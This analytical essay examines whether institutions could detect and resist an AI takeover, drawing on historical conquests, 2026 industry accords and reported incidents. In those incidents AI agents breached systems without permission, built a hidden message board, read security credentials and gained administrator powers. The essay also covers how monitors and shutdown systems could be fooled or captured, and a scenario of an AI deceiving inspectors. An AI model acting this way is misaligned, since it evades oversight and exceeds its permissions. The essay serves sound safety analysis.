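In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the others carried on. By Gan's figures, stopping alone would help a little, but Anthropic would bear most of the burden.

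Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then proposed that the whole industry slow down. In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for outside evaluators inside the companies, an agreement among developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, supported Amodei. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that a general slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. According to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Donald Trump dismissed the idea that AI could take over the world and said that the United States couldn't let China take the lead.

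These statements are some evidence against Karnofsky, because the heads of three leading developers said publicly that they would like to go more slowly. But such statements are easy to make, and Anthropic introduced two new models in November. UChicago Harris adds that companies may ask for common rules partly because such rules would relieve the pressure on them. Zuckerberg and Trump didn't sound as if they were waiting for others to slow down first. The industry and the government thus seem to include people on both sides of this debate, which makes a purely voluntary limit on speed unlikely to last.

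### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Trump described this as self-policing, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

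At a meeting on 3 December, the companies in the accord agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the same time.

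None of this limits how fast the companies develop AI, and Gan points out that making the accord law wouldn't change that. The audits could still make development safer. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent reduces the risk from 75 to 54 per cent, although the companies respond by racing harder. With the same share used for safety and a common limit on speed, the risk would be 4 per cent.

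The accord does little about secrecy either, since the companies don't have to publish what the auditors find. An agreement on speed would also face a legal obstacle, because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Gan notes that even the accord's meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

### The United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have made more progress on sharing information than on slowing AI development. In September, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference between them is that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

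On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he still described the incident channel as something the governments had agreed to set up.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised closer cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The US had tightened its restrictions on technology exports to China days earlier. The article attributes the new restrictions partly to divisions within Trump's administration, so the US government is divided internally as well as at odds with China.

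Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The article also quotes China's state news agency, which reported only that Xi wanted the countries to keep AI under human control. On the same day, Trump told a regional summit that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

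An incident channel could still be important, because an AI expelled from one country might hide in the other. Rivals can use such a channel while they compete. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles after they set up a hotline in 1963, but their leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to avoid misreading each other's movements. A channel will help against a misaligned AI only if a government is willing to admit that one of its companies has lost control of it.

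### How rivalry can protect

A company has reasons to hide its own failures, but it gains from finding a competitor's. For years, a team at Google has published security flaws in Apple's and Microsoft's software when those companies don't fix them in time. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results, including the unflattering ones. If there were only one AI developer, nobody else would have a competitor's expertise and motive to look for its mistakes.

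This protection mostly covers models that the public can use, but the most dangerous ones may still be inside the company. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms have more trouble keeping to a slower pace when each can hide its capabilities until it releases a product. Gan considers the opposite extreme, where every company publishes its capability research immediately. No company could then get ahead, and they would all slow down to the pace of the common rule. But foreign rivals and anyone else who wanted to misuse the research would get it too.

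Several independent centres of power are also harder to capture than one, as the Spaniards may have found with the Maya. A misaligned AI that controlled one company would still face the other companies, their models and several governments. Karnofsky guesses that many of the obstacles to an AI takeover would come from the difficulty of coordinating AIs across companies. He also hopes that responsible companies could use their own AIs to detect and counter a dangerous one.

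For this to work, the centres have to be independent. If three ministries run on the same company's AI, capturing that AI may be enough to capture all three. The centres also have to be roughly equal, because a company a year behind the leader may not understand what the leader's AI is doing.

In the economists' model, merging companies can reduce the pressure to race, but a merger would also leave fewer rivals to notice a failure and fewer companies that an AI would have to capture. A common rule could reduce the pressure while keeping the companies separate, but it needs a government able to enforce it on all of them.

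### A chief executive who relies on AI

The AI Futures Project's scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes how a merger of rivals could end badly. The head of OpenBrain, the leading American company, expects the government to push him aside and secretly makes the company's AIs loyal to himself. Officials then set up a committee to oversee the company, without knowing that the AI advising them works for him.

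The AI and the committee persuade the government to combine the American AI projects to stay ahead of China. The heads of the rival companies are suspicious and insist that their own AIs inspect OpenBrain's. OpenBrain's lead is only three to six months, but its AI is already good enough to deceive the inspectors, and officials attribute the rivals' remaining doubts to envy. Over the next few years the AI spreads through the economy, the government and the army. The chief executive makes the real decisions, though the president keeps his title.

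Division helps him in all three ways. The race with China justifies the merger, and secrecy inside the company hides what he has done. Above all, he uses the AI as a weapon against a government he fears, as Huáscar's supporters used the Spaniards.

The AI stays loyal in this story, so a person takes over rather than an AI. But the forecasters point out that if the AI had exploited the chief executive and later turned on him, events would have looked basically the same from outside. He can't inspect its goals any better than the officials can. His dependence on it partly explains how AI advisers could become the real rulers, which Kokotajlo left vague.

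The scenario assumes that a company can give its AIs the goals it wants while nobody else can check what those goals are, a combination the forecasters admit is awkward. It also assumes that the chief executive is hungry for power and that one company has a commanding lead, since close rivals would make it harder for any group to act against the government and the public.

The group's members put the chance that a chief executive becomes dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent, provided that no AI takes over first. These are guesses about a human seizure of power, so they are of little use for estimating the chance of an AI takeover. The members also think a suitably worried government could prevent this kind of seizure, and more easily than it could prevent misalignment. They recommend early transparency about what happens inside the companies and, later, tamper-proof oversight of every employee,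 including the chief executive.

### What would show that division is disabling

Rivals sometimes cooperate against a common danger. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox in the 1960s and 1970s, during the Cold War. But neither could use smallpox to gain an advantage in that campaign, while a government might hope to gain one by using a misaligned AI.

If an auditor found a dangerous fault and the company carried on because a competitor was ahead, that would be good evidence that risk-taking had left companies unable to respond. We will learn more from the first time an auditor objects to a valuable product than from whether companies hire auditors on time. If the company delays the product and loses customers as a result, competition is not yet strong enough to prevent a response.

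Secrecy would prevent an effective response if a company or government knew that an AI had escaped and kept quiet while it spread. Once the incident channel is working, both countries could record how long each warning takes to arrive. They would probably still have time to act together after a delay of hours, but might not after a delay of months.

The worst sign would be a government that refused to help shut down an escaped AI because the AI was useful to it or was hurting a rival. In the AI Futures Project's story of competing AIs, more than a dozen governments do this. American and Chinese officials and the AI companies could test how likely it is by rehearsing an escape. The organisers would secretly offer some players the AI's help against a competitor, and raise the value of the offer each round. An AI would have trouble finding allies like Huáscar's supporters if most players refused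 and warned the others even when they were losing, but it might find them easily if several accepted a modest offer.

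## Whether institutions would notice and withstand an attempt

A government could refuse every offer from an escaped AI and still lose to it because its institutions are fragile. Institutional fragility is how easily an organisation or state stops working when it loses its leaders, information or supplies. It is different from division, which is about whether leaders are willing to act together. Even a completely united state is fragile if only one person can give orders, if all news reaches that person by one route, or if a single company keeps its computers running.

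### The captured emperor and the Maya

After the Spaniards seized Atahualpa, his officials kept obeying him for about eight months. They brought in his ransom, and his general Chalcuchimac came to Cajamarca, where the Spaniards took him prisoner too. Two other generals, Quisquis and Rumiñahui, led serious resistance only after the Spaniards executed Atahualpa, and by then Pizarro had reinforcements.

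So the empire kept working after the capture, and for those eight months it worked largely for Pizarro. An AI could exploit the same weakness without imprisoning anyone if it controlled the messages between a leader and the people who carry out the leader's orders.

Holding Moctezuma captive stopped working for Cortés when the Aztecs turned to Moctezuma's brother Cuitláhuac. Aztec nobles chose each ruler from the royal family, so they had a recognised way to replace him. The Incas had no settled rule of succession, and Atahualpa's side had killed many of his rivals.

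More than a dozen small Maya states shared the Yucatán peninsula when the Spaniards first tried to conquer it in 1527, so the Spaniards had no emperor to capture. They gave up twice before they founded Mérida in 1542, and the last independent Maya kingdom, in the forests of northern Guatemala, held out until 1697.

Historians of Yucatán often give the lack of a central ruler as one reason its conquest took so long, since the surrender of one state didn't bind the next. But the region also had no gold or silver to attract Spaniards, and its people could escape into the forest. The claim that centralised empires fall faster has too many exceptions to be a general rule. The Taíno of Hispaniola lived under several chiefs and lost their island within about fifteen years. The K'iche Maya lost their capital within months of Alvarado's arrival in 1524, while the Incas, who had a centralised empire,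 kept a small independent state until 1572. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that capturing a ruler is a quick way to control people who all obey him. An attacker can't control a fragmented society this way, but may still defeat it.

### How long it took to notice

In 2026 AI agents entered several computer systems without permission, which gives us some evidence of how quickly modern institutions notice such things.

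| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When those affected learned of it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in the Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 to 11 September | Late September |
| Anthropic models in the systems of three organisations | From April | 23 to 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 19 to 20 July | By 16 July, without OpenAI's help | 16 July, and OpenAI's part on 21 July |

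The Medicare case has the fullest record, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from them. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but took another 29 days to email the agency. It wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message about 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on 15 September.

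By Australian dates, it took up to 54 days to notice the breach, another 29 to warn the agency and another 5 to act on the warning, a total of up to 88 days. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email. One of the minister's staff suggested briefing the institute because "we will get asked when they were advised".

Some of this delay was reasonable. The agency had rated the incident as low-impact, and ministers later called it relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But staff could judge the impact only after they read the email, twelve weeks after the agent had entered the portal.

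Anthropic was slow for a different reason, which was that it hadn't looked. A mistake in an outside company's test environment had given its models internet access, and Anthropic began checking for such cases on 23 July, only after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. It had found all three incidents by the next day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed (about one in 23,500), a count that Willison (2026) quotes from the company. Anthropic could therefore find very rare incidents within about a day, but they had gone unnoticed for up to three months. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* adds that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed either.

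Hugging Face noticed its attackers. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, when Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI got in touch to ask whether OpenAI was affected. Four days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

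OpenAI had the information to act much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May one of the company's teams saw an agent using the secret message board and others reaching the internet against the rules. When the agents' activity crashed a shared software system on 4 July, the people in charge of the response didn't know what that team had seen. Their repair happened to erase the message board, but they restarted the tests, and the agents built a new one within days.

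More cases came out later. On 4 September outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways (Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). By early October OpenAI had notified more than a hundred organisations about unauthorised activity. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

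### What the delays can show

The delays are good evidence that AI companies weren't watching their own tests closely enough. They don't reliably indicate how long a deliberate takeover attempt would go unnoticed, which could be longer or shorter.

A table of known incidents omits undiscovered ones, so the typical delay before discovery is probably longer than the table suggests. These agents were mostly trying to get answers to their tasks, and they left plenty of records. An AI that expected people to read the records later would try to keep its actions out of them.

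On the other hand, the companies had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards for the cybersecurity tests, and some of their monitoring was not running. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Still, a takeover would require many steps, and people could notice any of them.

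Withstanding an attack depends on people responding before the attacker has gone too far to stop. At Hugging Face, the agents gained administrator powers over several groups of servers in under 13 hours, according to Willison's timeline. Shortening the 88 days in the Medicare case to 20 would help little against an attacker that fast. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That is about the right speed, but nobody outside the company knows how often staff meet the target.

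### One source of information

Governments and the public learned about most of these incidents from the company whose agents had caused them. This arrangement is fragile even if the company is honest, because officials can't find what the company has missed.

Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained to OpenAI's chief executive in September that the company had not released the logs he had asked for. According to Fortune (2026), METR and Redwood Research, the two outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, covered only 7 to 13 July because OpenAI had asked them to. OpenAI's timeline puts the first note on the message board on 12 May, eight weeks before that period began.

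California sued OpenAI on 16 November. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had made public. If the number is right, a state government needed its legal powers to learn it. California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported the 80-plus cases itself, that they are not confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims.

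### Relying on AI to control AI

An institution may notice an attempt but be unable to respond because it needs the AI to do so. This could happen in at least three kinds of work.

The first is security. OpenAI searched billions of agent runs to find cases like the Medicare breach, and Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* puts the data still under review in the autumn at about 50 petabytes. People can't read that much, so companies have to search it largely with AI. OpenAI also wants its models to keep attacking its defences to find weak points. If it began to suspect its best model, it would have to investigate with a weaker one or rely on the one it suspected. The tools are also exposed. In July the agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included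 credentials from its security monitoring tool.

Tampering with software could also go unnoticed, and AI models increasingly write the programs that run and restrict other AI models. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed how to alter a compiler, the program that turns a programmer's text into something a computer can run, so that it secretly added a way into other programs and passed the alteration on to new versions of itself. A programmer who read the text of any of these programs would find nothing wrong. If an AI had written most of a company's software, the company might have to rebuild its shutdown system from older, trusted parts before relying on it.

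Companies have also begun to use AI for safety research. Anthropic had Claude develop methods for correcting misbehaviour in AI models, with encouraging results. But the company says the misbehaviour was narrow, its tests are only a rough guide to behaviour in real use, and it didn't check whether the improvements would last through a lot more training. People can use Claude's methods safely only if they can judge them independently, and that will become harder if experts leave or lose practice.

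None of this prevents a response yet, but it resembles the Incas' position in one respect. An organisation with only one way of getting things done will keep using that method after someone else has taken control of it.

### What the pauses showed

The best evidence that AI companies can still respond is that they stopped some of their own work in 2026. On 19 July, the day of the security alert, OpenAI began shutting down the tests involved. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company isolated the model mainly responsible and paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. In a separate post that month, OpenAI said that a significant number of other jobs would stay paused until they met stricter security rules.

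Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and its own tests for a shorter time. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some still needed manual review at the end of August, according to OODA Loop. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features.

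These pauses slowed both companies in a close race, so they are better evidence than a promise. But they were an easy test of whether people can switch off an AI they depend on. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only, so no hospital or ministry needed it, and customers kept using the released models throughout. As far as anyone knows, the models did nothing to resist the pauses. Withdrawing a model that the company's own engineers and thousands of other organisations use every day would be a harder test.

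OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually trigger a shutdown without any human decision. This would help against an attack that spreads in hours. It would also make the shutdown system an obvious target, because an AI that controlled it could prevent a real shutdown or cause false ones until people disabled the system.

### Succession and separate commands

Most modern governments are better prepared than the Incas for the loss of a leader. Lyndon Johnson took the oath of office a little over two hours after John F. Kennedy was assassinated in 1963. Since 1967 the US constitution has also allowed the vice president, with the agreement of most of the cabinet, to take over from a president who is unable to do the job.

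Such rules help much less when a leader seems to be in charge but isn't. If an AI forged a president's orders, or chose what the president got to read, nobody would know to replace anyone. Protection then has to come from people who can check an order by another route and refuse it.

In April 1961 a group of retired French generals seized Algiers. President de Gaulle broadcast an appeal to the troops, and many conscripts heard it on transistor radios and refused to follow the rebel officers. The revolt collapsed within days. The soldiers had a source of information that their officers didn't control, and they could recognise de Gaulle's voice. AI can imitate a voice, so soldiers today would need a better way to tell which orders were real.

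*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) proposes the Chilean coup of 1973 as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. On 11 September the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende, whose coalition had won 44 per cent of the vote in congressional elections six months earlier. Chin writes that Allende could do little to stop the military from defecting, and that 17 years of dictatorship followed. He accepts that people carried out the whole coup, but thinks an AI might one day organise something similar remotely.

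The comparison is most useful for showing how few posts the plotters needed to control. The army's loyal commander, Carlos Prats, had resigned in August, and his successor, Augusto Pinochet, joined the plot. On the day of the coup, other plotters took over the navy and the national police from their commanders. Most soldiers and police then obeyed orders that came through the usual chain of command. The armed forces also silenced most of the radio stations that supported Allende, so Allende had far less chance than de Gaulle of reaching the troops.

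In other ways Chile is a poor precedent. The plotters already had weapons and men, which an AI would first have to acquire. The government also had warning, because loyal troops had stopped a coup attempt by a tank regiment in June. Chile was bitterly divided, so the coup is at least as good an example of division as of fragility. In 1988 Chileans voted against keeping Pinochet in power, whereas people could not reverse an AI takeover.

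### Which weaknesses are growing

Today, warnings are slow and institutions depend on the developer's own account. Companies have closed some of the gaps in monitoring that existed in July. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in this kind of training or in tests.

Institutions seem increasingly vulnerable because they rely more on AI for security, software and research, and because newer models are harder to check. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that the reasoning of its Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models. Anthropic says that its pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found, and that monitoring gets harder as models advance.

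Companies could measure all of these weaknesses with an unannounced drill. A small team would release a harmless program that behaved like an escaped agent, and record how long other staff took to notice it, warn anyone affected and stop it. The team would then repeat the drill with the company's AI tools switched off, and again with a forged message from the chief executive telling staff to ignore the alarm. Governments could also measure how long a warning took to get from a public inbox to someone with the authority to act.

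Staff would have to stop the program in less than the 13 hours that the agents needed at Hugging Face, and later models will probably be faster. If staff could do this only with their AI tools running, the company would depend on systems that it might have to switch off in a real emergency. If the forged message was enough to stop the response, the company would have much the same weakness as the Inca empire, which kept obeying Atahualpa after his capture.
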